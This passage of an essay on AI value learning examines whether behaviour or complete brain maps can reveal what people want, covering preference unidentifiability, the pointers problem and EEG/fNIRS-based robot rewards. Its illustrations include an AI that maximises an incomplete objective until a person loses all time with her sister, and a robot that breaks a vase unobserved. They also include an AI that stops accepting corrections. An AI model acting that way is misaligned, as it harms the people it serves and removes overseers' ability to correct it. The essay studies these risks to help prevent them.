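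Baker hopes the mechanisms behind values are separate enough from the rest of the brain for researchers to understand them in isolation. If they aren't, he argues, human morality depends on every computation in the brain. Ordinary training would then fail because it doesn't reproduce a whole brain. Only emulations would be aligned, and neuroscience would still be necessary.

The second half of this argument is too strong, because an AI might learn to act well without performing all the computations behind human morality, just as a calculator can multiply without copying how a person does it. One commenter likewise suggested that a moral system for AI could be simpler than a human mind.

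Another commenter compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits whatever hole it is in. Upbringing, social pressure and the brain's physical limits help shape a person's values. If someone moved the same decision-making process into a brain hundreds of times larger, the resulting values might no longer fit. Baker replied that most people would not easily lose the desire to spare their friends and family. He said that working out which conditions keep values stable might be hard, but that it would be a technical problem and would not require anyone to define justice.

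This reply works better for strong, widely shared values than for finer ones. Another exchange under the post raises a problem that experiments may not solve. Researchers have to decide which of the brain's influences on behaviour count as values before they can isolate the mechanisms behind those values. For example, a circuit that makes people favour their own group might be a source of loyalty, a bias, or both.

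### Predicting many values from a few

People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that it can be solved because values have a generative rational structure, in which some values give rise to others. An AI could then infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. He thinks modelling values as simple utility functions has obscured this possibility.

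Suppose Nora pays extra for tea from a garden that treats its pickers well. She might care about the pickers, or she might have heard that such gardens grow better tea. With invented numbers, an AI starts by giving each explanation a 50% chance. It thinks she would pay extra with a probability of 60% if she cared about the pickers and 20% if she cared only about taste. After seeing her pay, it calculates

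P(cares about pickers | pays extra) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

The AI can now predict Nora's view of something she has never considered, such as a plan for better housing for the pickers. If people who care about the pickers have a 90% chance of supporting the plan and others have a 30% chance, the chance that Nora supports it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%, up from 60% before she bought the tea.

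This is one of the more promising ways to look for the short rules that could rank a huge number of outcomes. Brain data might also help if it showed whether Nora was thinking about the pickers or the taste. But the method relies on her values fitting together rationally, so it should work best for things she wants for the sake of something else. If she cares about both the pickers and wild nature, and the new housing would destroy a forest, the AI also needs to know how she would weigh them, which she may never have decided.

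De Font-Reaulx's approach at least starts from things Nora already values. A developer who copied only the general process would have to decide what sort of life the AI should learn from, and that choice could change the AI's values. People with much the same innate drives grow up to be nurses, monks and dictators. Even if the copied process worked perfectly, it might produce an AI with values that some person could have had, without showing whether Nora wants the housing or the forest.

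## What a complete map of a brain leaves open

Suppose researchers had a map of every neuron and connection in Nora's brain and could use it to predict what she would do in any situation. They would still have to decide which parts of the map represent her desires and which represent her mistakes. They would also have to work out what her desires are about, because she can want things that are outside her brain, such as Ruth's company.

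### A dieter and a slice of cake

Nora has decided to lose weight. When Ruth brings a cake to tea, Nora eats a slice, but she never buys cake herself. She may be doing what she wants, because she enjoys cake but not enough to go to the shop for it. Or she may want to be healthy but give in to any food within reach.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's *policy*, written π, is a full account of what they would do in every situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation, and the planner, p, turns those scores into a policy, biases included. Together they explain the person if

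p(R) = π.

The paper assumes that the AI already knows π perfectly. The AI would learn nothing from watching Nora for longer, because it can already predict everything she will do.

The paper's first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy π. The proof uses a planner p that ignores its input, so that p(R) = π for every reward function R. Nora's behaviour therefore fits a desire for health, a desire for cake or a desire to see Ruth ruined.

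The table gives six explanations of Nora's behaviour, with invented scores. In all six, she eats the cake on the table and leaves the cake in the shop.

| Explanation | Score for eating / leaving cake on the table | Score for buying / not buying cake | How she chooses | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, acts well | 5 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the higher score | Bring her cake |
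| Wants health, acts badly | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | Takes the higher score, but eats any food within reach | Keep cake away from her |
| Wants nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed list of actions | Nothing in particular |
| Wants to do whatever she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher score | Preserve her habits |
| Wants to avoid whatever she does | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower score | Make her break her habits |
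| Wants ill health, acts badly | 0 / −5 | 0 / −5 | Takes the lower score, but eats any food within reach | Press cake on her |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of these explanations degenerate: that Nora wants nothing, that she wants to do whatever she does, and that she wants to avoid it. Anyone could construct them for any person without learning anything about that person. The explanation in which she wants ill health reverses both halves of the one in which she wants health. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel.

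An AI can't avoid this problem by being cautious. Suppose it has to decide each day whether to serve Nora cake. If she wants cake, getting it is worth 1 to her and going without is worth −1. If she wants to diet, the values are reversed. Compared with the best choice, always serving cake loses 2 a day if she wants to diet, and never serving it loses 2 a day if she wants cake. Tossing a coin loses 1 a day on average in either case. The paper uses a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that the problem is general. Whatever plan the AI follows, there is a reward function consistent with Nora's behaviour for which the plan loses at least half of the largest possible loss.

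### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation of Nora yields her policy once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward function. Another short instruction turns her policy into any of the degenerate explanations. If each instruction takes at most c bits, then

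K(any explanation) ≥ K(π) − c

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(π) + c.

If Nora's policy takes a billion bits to describe and c is 1,000, no explanation can be more than 2,000 bits shorter than a degenerate one. Reversing an explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity gives little basis for deciding whether she wants health or illness.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate explanations. One suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a mix of degenerate explanations could meet this requirement, with one used for some situations and a different one for the rest.

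Some of these results are more secure than others. The theorem that any reward function fits any policy needs no special assumptions. The results about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the instructions are short. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The result about running time has only a sketched proof.

The paper also conjectures that an explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. The argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify, for every situation, how far Nora's choices fall short of what she wants, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she offers for wine. The degenerate explanations need no such detail. People's judgments of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that a sensible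 explanation contains information about whoever is judging as well as about Nora.

This argument is not conclusive. The shortest program that generates Nora's behaviour might be one that runs her actual desires and biases. In that case the sensible explanation would be about as short as the policy itself, however complicated it looked. But it would be only slightly shorter than its rivals, and which explanation is shortest could depend on the programming language.

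The same reasoning might seem to count against using Occam's razor in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. For any two theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

If the theories make identical predictions, the last fraction is always 1, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. This is harmless in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters for preferences because the AI would act on the explanation it chose. In an example from a comment under the post, an AI might decide that a person drinks coffee only because of some limitation, and help them stop. It might equally decide that the person is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since they would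 want it after trying it.

### Wiring without labels

Armstrong and Mindermann do describe a case in which looking inside helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards he could hold would beat her, but he has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to fall for her and expect to flatter him by losing, having judged his hand by his confidence. If her program estimates her odds of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are *below* 50%, she wants Bob.

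This works only because a programmer has given the parts of Alice's program helpful names, such as "chance of winning". Neurons don't have names. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowing the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. *White-box* knowledge is knowing the algorithm that produces its behaviour. One commenter compared white-box knowledge to reading a program in which random strings have replaced all the names. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

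A complete brain map gives white-box knowledge of how a brain produces behaviour. Suppose Nora's map shows one circuit that becomes active when she sees cake and another that opposes it, more strongly on days when she has weighed herself. At tea the first circuit is stronger, and she eats the cake. One person could label the first circuit her desire and the second an anxiety she picked up from magazines, while another could label the second her desire and the first a weakness inherited from ancestors who were often short of food. Both descriptions fit the same wiring and predict the same behaviour, so the map does not determine which labels to use. Neither would a perfect emulation of Nora, which would have the same unlabelled parts.

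More extreme labellings also fit. Armstrong points out that one could label almost the entire brain as action-selecting machinery and reduce beliefs and preferences to thin channels that pass information along. This corresponds to the explanation in which Nora wants nothing. It is also simpler than a sensible labelling, because nobody has to specify the boundaries between parts.

Even when we know an agent's complete algorithm and it is very simple, what the agent wants can be ambiguous. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The agent may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, in which case the switch frees it from some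 constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. One commenter thought we could use biology to decide, since a switch that reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness would presumably have damaged it. But humans have goals other than evolutionary fitness, so this standard would give strange results, such as counting a couple's decision not to have children as damage.

Artificial neural networks provide a test, because researchers can read every number inside them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes *thought logging*, a record of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. He treats it as a long-term project. Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because the same concepts appear in a plan to kill humans and a plan not to. Recovering a whole sentence is not enough either, because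 the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Researchers have done little work on desires so far. Complete access to these networks has made it easier to look for labels that distinguish desires from other attitudes, but it hasn't supplied them.

### Ruling out the absurd explanations

One could reply that an explanation of Nora should match the steps her brain takes as well as her actions. That would seem to rule out the idea that she wants nothing and follows a fixed list, because her brain contains no such list and visibly compares options. One commenter on Armstrong's informal version suggested that simplicity might be enough after all if we used a stricter definition of which explanations fit.

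Another commenter, Veedrac, objected that the theorem treats planners and reward functions as abstract objects, and so doesn't show that simplicity fails to distinguish a *physical* person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* similarly suggests that a person's preferences may be some function f(a, b, c, …) of features of the brain, where f exists only in the minds of interpreters, not in that brain.

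Requiring an explanation to match the brain's own steps seems to rule out the fixed list, and probably the reversed explanation too. But it doesn't rule out either the cake explanation or the health explanation, because both correctly describe what real circuits do.

Ordinary assumptions about people can also rule out readings. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was reason enough to reject any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed, and that a modest number of such tests would remove most of the dangerous reward functions. Armstrong answered that each yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, and that so many tests would be needed that adding them would amount to writing out the right reward function by hand. The commenter then proposed scoring explanations partly by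 whether the reward function itself favours what people do. This would rule out a desire to be stabbed, but it would also tend to count every bad habit as a desire, and the question about the cake is whether Nora's habit is a desire.

Armstrong is more hopeful than his theorem might suggest. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argues that the assumptions needed to extract a person's preferences can be much simpler than the preferences themselves. Some would concern the brain's structure, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that sudden changes in preferences usually accompany a personal crisis. In a companion post to the one on levels of access, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which an AI needs only a few such assumptions and labelled examples. In the pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that the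 AI can't separate them even with many examples.

The assumption that preferences change slowly helps with Nora's case only after someone has decided whether the relevant preference is today's craving or a lifelong taste. If it is the craving, the assumption seems to favour health, because a craving passes in minutes and she has been dieting for a year. But she has liked cake since childhood, so the assumption could also favour cake.

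### What people assume about each other

The strongest evidence that desires can be inferred is that people infer each other's all the time. Ruth can probably tell whether Nora would thank her for bringing fruit instead of cake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about desires and mistakes that they did not learn from observation alone. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong therefore calls the task "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". The AI can take the assumptions from people instead of deriving them from first principles. One assumption he proposes in *Humans interpreting humans* is that a person's model of someone else's preferences is informative about those preferences.

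Armstrong thinks people find such judgements easy because they have evolved machinery for empathy. "Thor is angry" can seem a simpler explanation of a thunderstorm than electromagnetism, but only because the human brain already contains a model of anger. An AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. But today's language models learn from human writing, so most of them would presumably guess, without any brain map, that a dieter who eats cake wants to lose weight and gave in to temptation.

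Shared assumptions also have limits. One of Armstrong's commenters thought people read each other well mainly within groups of similar people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Two people who know Nora equally well might disagree about the cake without either misreading her brain.

Another approach is to learn from cases where the answer is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone can't reveal rewards. They train a model on behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer one directly from the other without a theory of how people make mistakes. In robot tasks, it inferred the rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor the demonstrations were. The method requires the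 behaviour it later interprets to be of the same kind as its training data. It also needs correct rewards to train on, so to interpret dieters, researchers would need a set of dieters whose true wants they already knew.

For some kinds of mistake, there is a fact to compare the person's mind with. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn by trial and error but misperceive the results. Suppose Nora is choosing between several cafés. She always recognises a good pot of tea, but takes 40% of bad pots for good ones. If half the pots at one café are good, she will experience

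0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%

of them as good. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices would have exactly the same statistical pattern as those of an unbiased person whose cafés served correspondingly more good tea. An observer who saw only her choices could do no better than guess whether she was biased.

Intervention can sometimes separate the two. Suppose Nora's bias depends on what she already believes, so that she discounts a bad pot from a café she trusts. An experimenter could arrange a long run of bad pots there. An unbiased customer would stop going, but Nora would probably keep coming back. The researchers prove that a long enough run exposes this kind of bias if she is confident enough at the start, but the method can fail when the bias is fixed.

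Brain data could be very useful here, because the observer in the proof sees neither the quality of the tea nor how Nora perceives it. A scan that showed her brain registering a bad pot as good would reveal the error without any intervention. The monkey recordings similarly helped locate errors in choices between juices. But with the cake, Nora may have made no factual mistake. She knows what is in it and how she will feel afterwards, so there may be nothing outside her brain to show which circuit is in error.

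### If having a desire is a matter of interpretation

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed radical interpretation, the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. As Chalmers explains, Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger and asked how to get from those facts to what the stranger believes and wants. A perfect brain scanner would leave us with almost exactly Lewis's problem.

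In Daniel Dennett's account of the *intentional stance*, the interpreter treats Karl as a rational agent, works out what he ought to believe, given his situation, and what he ought to want, and predicts that he will act on those beliefs and desires. For Davidson and Dennett, having a desire is partly a matter of being best interpreted as having it. Their procedures, much like Armstrong's, need assumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and want. On their view, if two interpretations of Nora were equally good by every standard, there would be no hidden fact about which was right for a scanner to miss.

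Armstrong's distinction between predicting behaviour and satisfying preferences makes this less comforting for AI. People adopt Dennett's stance to predict behaviour, so they can judge an interpretation by its predictions. An AI trying to satisfy Nora's preferences needs a different test, because interpretations that predict her behaviour equally well may lead it to do opposite things.

An intermediate position is that desires are real patterns that simplify the description of behaviour. A comment under *Learning human preferences* gives the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends and every player starts skating the other way. A description that separates the teams' goals from their tactics needs only one detail changed, instead of having to be redone from scratch. If Nora moved to a house next to a bakery, an interpretation that separated her desires from her weaknesses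 might likewise need only a small change to predict her new behaviour. Armstrong replies that the division giving the shortest description may not correctly identify preferences, and that researchers should test whether it does.

Other philosophers think the nature of desire determines what to look for. On Schroeder's theory, Nora wants whatever her brain treats as a reward for learning. A complete map could show what that is, and it would probably show that she wants both cake and health. This seems the most natural description of a dieter, and it makes her case less puzzling because neither circuit has to be a mistake. But an AI with one shopping list would still have to decide which desire to serve. Schroeder's theory doesn't determine which, and Nora's brain may not contain a settled answer.

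### People one will never meet, and ghosts

Suppose everyone agrees on the labels, and Nora wants the people who pick her tea to be happy. To satisfy this desire, an AI would need to know what the desire refers to in the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem, because a desire seems to point from a person's mind to something outside it.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth starts by observing that people care about the actual state of the world, not just their impressions of it, and that the things they care about are mostly things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. Nora wants the pickers to be happy, and a false report that they were wouldn't satisfy her. But even when a person is in front of her, her mind has to infer this from the light reaching her eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*.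 Nora's values are therefore defined in terms of her world model, her mind's internal picture of what exists, although she wants them satisfied in the world itself.

Behaviour reveals very little about some of these values. Suppose Nora's utility is a sum of separate parts, including one for a picker in Assam whom she will never meet or hear of. Tea gives her 3, coffee gives her 2, and the picker's happiness contributes some amount H. When she chooses a drink, she compares

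(3 + H) − (2 + H) = 1.

H cancels out. Her choice can't show how much she cares about the picker if nothing she does affects that person. She also doesn't need to work out H, so her brain may never represent this picker. A complete map would contain only her general concern for people and whatever would let her apply it to a new case. De Font-Reaulx's method of inferring some values from others might fill the gap, but the AI would have to supply the picker from its own knowledge.

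Asking Nora to judge possible futures is unreliable for a related reason. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person won't mark that world down. If they include news photographs of mass graves and the person ranks that world low, the AI may learn only that people don't want genocides to appear in the news. Recording the person's brain during the test wouldn't help, because the brain can't react to what the pictures omit.

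In another of Wentworth's examples, someone pays for a plaque with their name on it to leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician quietly removes the plaque before launch, the customer may never find out. The customer's brain is the same either way, but they get what they wanted only if the plaque is on board.

Some concepts refer to nothing. Suppose Nora puts out a cup of tea every evening for her grandmother's ghost and wants the ghost to be happy. Her brain map might show the concept in perfect detail, including what she thinks pleases ghosts. If the AI adopts her world model, it will make tea for a ghost that doesn't exist, and it will share all her other false beliefs. If the AI uses its own, more accurate model, that model will contain no ghost for it to make happy.

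Concepts of things that exist also cause difficulty. Nora would apply her concept of her sister Ruth both to Ruth and to a perfect simulation of Ruth. The concept worked well for decades because Nora never had to tell the two apart. A scan can show how she would respond in every situation she might meet, including an encounter with the simulation, but not which responses would be errors. If she would accept the simulation as Ruth, the AI has to decide whether she would have found her sister or been deceived.

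### When two minds must share a concept

One commenter on *The Pointers Problem* thought a person could solve it by describing the concept in words, since an advanced AI will understand English very well. Wentworth replied that the AI might well have the right concept, but its designers would still need a way to identify that concept and make the AI pursue it. Another commenter doubted that the AI's concept would match the person's. By "fusion power generator", a person may mean something that includes safety precautions, while the AI's concept might cover only what produces power most efficiently. An AI could also predict how people use a word without meaning the same thing by it.

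There is good evidence that minds share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee such a match.

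A pot of well-stirred tea illustrates Wentworth and Lorell's result. A spoonful from either side is enough to determine the temperature of the tea, a property they call *redundancy*. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one spoonful gives no further information about the other, which they call *mediation*. If another mind makes the same predictions about the spoonfuls, and has its own concept that fully explains why they are related, that concept must capture everything the spoonfuls have in common. This includes the temperature, since each spoonful reveals it, so the other mind's concept can be translated into temperature even if that mind has never heard of heat. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a concept that satisfies mediation has this guarantee only if it is also redundant. The guarantee also survives small departures from both conditions.

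This is progress on part of the problem, because it explains how an AI with a very different world model could still find what Nora means by "temperature", and perhaps by "tree". It is less clear that "company" or "a good life" meets the theorem's conditions. To be redundant, a concept has to be recoverable from each of several separate parts of the world, and one afternoon may reveal little about whether a whole life is going well. The two minds also have to agree in their predictions about these things. The theorem also can't provide a counterpart for the ghost if the world contains no ghosts.

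### Letting the person decide

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a translation from outside, because people have their own preferences about how their values should carry over to a better picture of the world. He thinks the AI should learn how a person forms and revises beliefs, along with their values. If the AI came to believe that the moon is made of blue cheese and planned accordingly, Nora would have good reason to distrust its plans, even if it had copied her values perfectly. She would lose nothing by having the AI reason from her starting beliefs instead, because if she trusted the AI's own model of the world, an AI that started from her beliefs would trust it too.

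Demski wants the AI to use the ways of revising beliefs that Nora would endorse on reflection, rather than whatever beliefs it could extract from her brain or behaviour, because he knows that people's actual beliefs are a poor guide. People have practice at revising their beliefs, because they often discover that something they valued does not exist as they imagined it. On learning there is no ghost, Nora might give up the evening cup, keep it as a way of remembering her grandmother, or start taking tea to an elderly neighbour. The AI should handle her concern for the ghost in the way she would think right.

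Wentworth found much of this persuasive but expected a general method of translation to work in most cases. It could report an error when it met a concept like the ghost, and only those cases would need Demski's approach. Another contributor proposed a formal version in which the person starts with a loose picture of the world that leaves many details open. Each detailed theory then comes with a rule for mapping its states back onto that picture:

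value of a state in the new theory = value of the matching state in the original picture.

If Nora's original picture contains only "people" and "how they feel", she can learn about neurons without losing track of what she values, as long as the new theory specifies which arrangements of neurons are people. The proposal works when the original picture is general enough to be compatible with the truth, which may not be the case if the picture requires ghosts to exist.

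Demski's reply seems right about who should have the final say, and it leaves a use for a brain map, which could help predict how Nora would react to the news about her grandmother. But her first reaction might be despair or a refusal to believe it, and she might not endorse either. To find out what she would endorse, the AI would have to decide how she should reflect on the news, and that decision could change the answer, as it could with a simulated Nora.

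## Using brain readings as an AI's objective

An AI can learn from Nora's brain without understanding everything in it. Suppose a robot carrying her teapot swings it close to a vase. Her brain reacts within a fraction of a second, and the robot could use that reaction to learn to keep the teapot away from vases. Several laboratories have trained simulated robots on signals like this. It becomes a problem when an AI treats such a reading as everything the person wants and pursues it as hard as it can.

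### Rewards from a reaction to mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a numerical reward. If it earns the reward only for finishing a task, it may never succeed by chance and so learn nothing. Designers can add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, but this takes expertise, and they have to design new rewards for each task.

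An AI might be able to get feedback from brain signals. When people see something go wrong, EEG picks up a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), this response is involuntary and correlates with people's judgements of what a machine is doing, so the machine can collect feedback without interrupting anyone. Earlier systems often treated the response as simply present or absent.

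Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis at Korea University, turned the response into a graded reward. A decoder estimates how likely it is that a stretch of EEG contains an error response, and the robot receives

reward from the brain = 1 − P(error response).

If the decoder's estimate is 80% as the teapot passes close to the vase, the robot gets a reward of 0.2. If the estimate is 10% when the robot takes a wider path, it gets 0.9. The program combines this reward with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

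Kim tested the method on a simulated arm that had to carry a red can past other objects. The EEG came from 12 people, and the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most of them. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal and in none without it. With step-by-step rewards that Kim designed by hand, it succeeded in 54%.

However, none of the 12 people watched the simulated arm. They had watched a real robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, and Kim replayed their EEG recordings during training. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy EEG signal can provide feedback to a learning program, but not that the feedback reflected anyone's opinion of the simulated arm.

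It is also unclear how much weight a robot should give the signal. Kim tried three weights and got the best results with the highest, 0.7. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a similar system succeeded 22% of the time without brain feedback, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and only 14% with a weight of 0.5. Results varied so widely between runs that small differences mean little, but giving the brain signal more weight evidently doesn't always help.

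### Rewards from blood oxygen

Researchers have also tried fNIRS, although its signal lags five to seven seconds behind events. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people to watch or control a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, the program played well at first, then began to play badly partway through each round. The decoders had to distinguish good play from bad using activity in the prefrontal cortex.

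The researchers report F1 scores, which are high only if a decoder finds most of the bad stretches and raises few false alarms. The decoders averaged 0.67 when sorting performance into two grades (guessing would score 0.50) and 0.46 with three grades (guessing, 0.33). Decoders trained on a single person did better, at 0.79 and 0.75. Decoders mostly did no better than guessing on people who had provided no training data. Adding a small sample of each new person's data raised the two-grade scores only to between 0.52 and 0.57. Boredom may have weakened the signal, since participants found watching the lander and the bird dull.

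A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. The arm learned faster when the signal adjusted the program's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. Adding the signal to the reward itself made little or no difference. When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, the improvement shrank, which suggests that the signal had caused it. The signal helped only if the program received it early in training.

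An error response also comes too late to prevent the error. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem in self-driving cars. A model learns to predict the EEG response from images of the road, and the prediction becomes part of the car's reward. Nobody has to wear an EEG cap while the car drives, but the car relies on predicted brain responses, which may be inaccurate on unfamiliar roads.

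### A verdict on what just happened

These signals roughly indicate whether the person thought something they just watched was a mistake. If mistakes happen half the time, a reading that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.28 bit of information, and it doesn't identify the mistake. Nora might be reacting to the vase, the robot's speed, or the robot having brought the wrong pot. With fNIRS, it may not even be clear which of the last few movements bothered her. A robot arm can work out the cause over thousands of attempts, but an AI that reorganises a country's farming can't repeat the experiment.

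The researchers also knew in advance what the machines should do. In the fNIRS studies, the labels measured how far the program's actions departed from nearly optimal play, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that a person watching may have judged the actions differently. The decoders could therefore help a program reach a goal the researchers had already chosen, but nobody used them to discover that goal.

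A person can also judge only what they see. If a robot were rewarded only for the absence of error responses, it would lose no reward by breaking the vase while Nora was in the next room. Kim's penalties for collisions guard against this, but only because Kim thought to include them.

### Nine hours a week

A small calculation shows what can happen when an AI maximises an objective that leaves something out. Suppose it plans how Nora spends nine free hours a week. She spends *a* hours gardening, *b* hours reading and *c* hours with her sister Ruth. The first hour of each is worth most to her:

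true value = √a + √b + √c, where a + b + c = 9.

The AI has learned from her brain how much she values gardening and reading, but not how much she values Ruth's company, so it maximises √a + √b. The table shows a route it might take from her present week to the highest-scoring one.

| Hours gardening, reading, with Ruth | Value the AI measures | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
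| 2.5, 2.5, 4 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The AI's changes help Nora until she reaches three hours of each, the best week she could have. After that, the measured value keeps rising, from 3 to 4.24, while the true value falls from 5 to 4.24. By the end, Nora never sees Ruth. Someone who checked only the early changes would have concluded that the AI understood her well.

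The damage here has a limit because √c can't fall below zero. It would have no limit if each activity were worth the natural logarithm of its hours, since every hundredfold cut in Nora's time with Ruth would take another 4.6 off the true value. The hours freed by each cut would add less and less to the measured value.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the AI's reward function includes only some of them, and resources are limited. If increasing any included attribute always raises the reward, and the optimisation settles on a final state, it drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. The paper also gives exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward function indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

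These results depend on competition for resources between what the objective includes and what it omits. If Ruth liked to help in the garden, more gardening would mean more of her company, and leaving her out of the objective would do less harm. Incomplete measures are often useful for this reason. But a more capable AI can find more uses for whatever its objective omits.

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to models in which workers who are paid for measurable results neglect the employer's other aims. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the alignment problem to an incomplete contract. No contract lists everything a gardener should avoid doing, and people manage partly because law and custom fill the gaps. An AI would also need something to fill the gaps in its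 objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that letting the person update the reward function over time can lead to better results. If Nora noticed that she missed Ruth once they were down to one hour a week together, she could add company to the AI's objective, and the AI would return to three hours of each. This works only if she notices in time and the AI still accepts changes.

### When a small error stays small

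Leaving out Ruth is a large error, and smaller errors might do little damage. An AI that infers a reward function from behaviour needs a model of how the person plans, including their biases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate this model has to be.

Their first result is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, however small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person who stays within that error and would plausibly have produced the observed actions, but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof gives this person a bias at exactly the actions the AI observed. Suppose the AI saw Nora pour 212.4 millilitres of tea. An extreme attraction to amounts very close to 212.4 would hardly change her behaviour overall, but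 it would distort the AI's only observation. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so closely.

The second result is more hopeful. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × average error in the model.

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its predictions differ from the person's behaviour, averaged over situations the person meets. The constant *k* reflects how strongly the condition holds. If *k* is 4 and the model's error is 0.1, the expected error in the reward is at most 0.05, and halving the model's error halves this limit. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising the value of tea makes Nora less likely to choose coffee, raising it further never makes her more likely to choose coffee. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding condition fails.

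They also tested the idea with simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards. Then they collected data from ten real people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the model of the players improved, so did the AI's estimate of where they were trying to land.

This strengthens the case for using brain data to detect misperceptions, as with Nora's pots of tea, since a better model of her behaviour should lead to better estimates of what she wants. But the analysis assumes that the data fit only one true reward function, so it doesn't address whether the dieting Nora wants cake or health. The AI in the experiments also had to infer only a single number. And a small error in the reward function can still lead to a large loss, because some environments greatly magnify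 such errors, as Hong and colleagues point out.

### An AI that keeps asking

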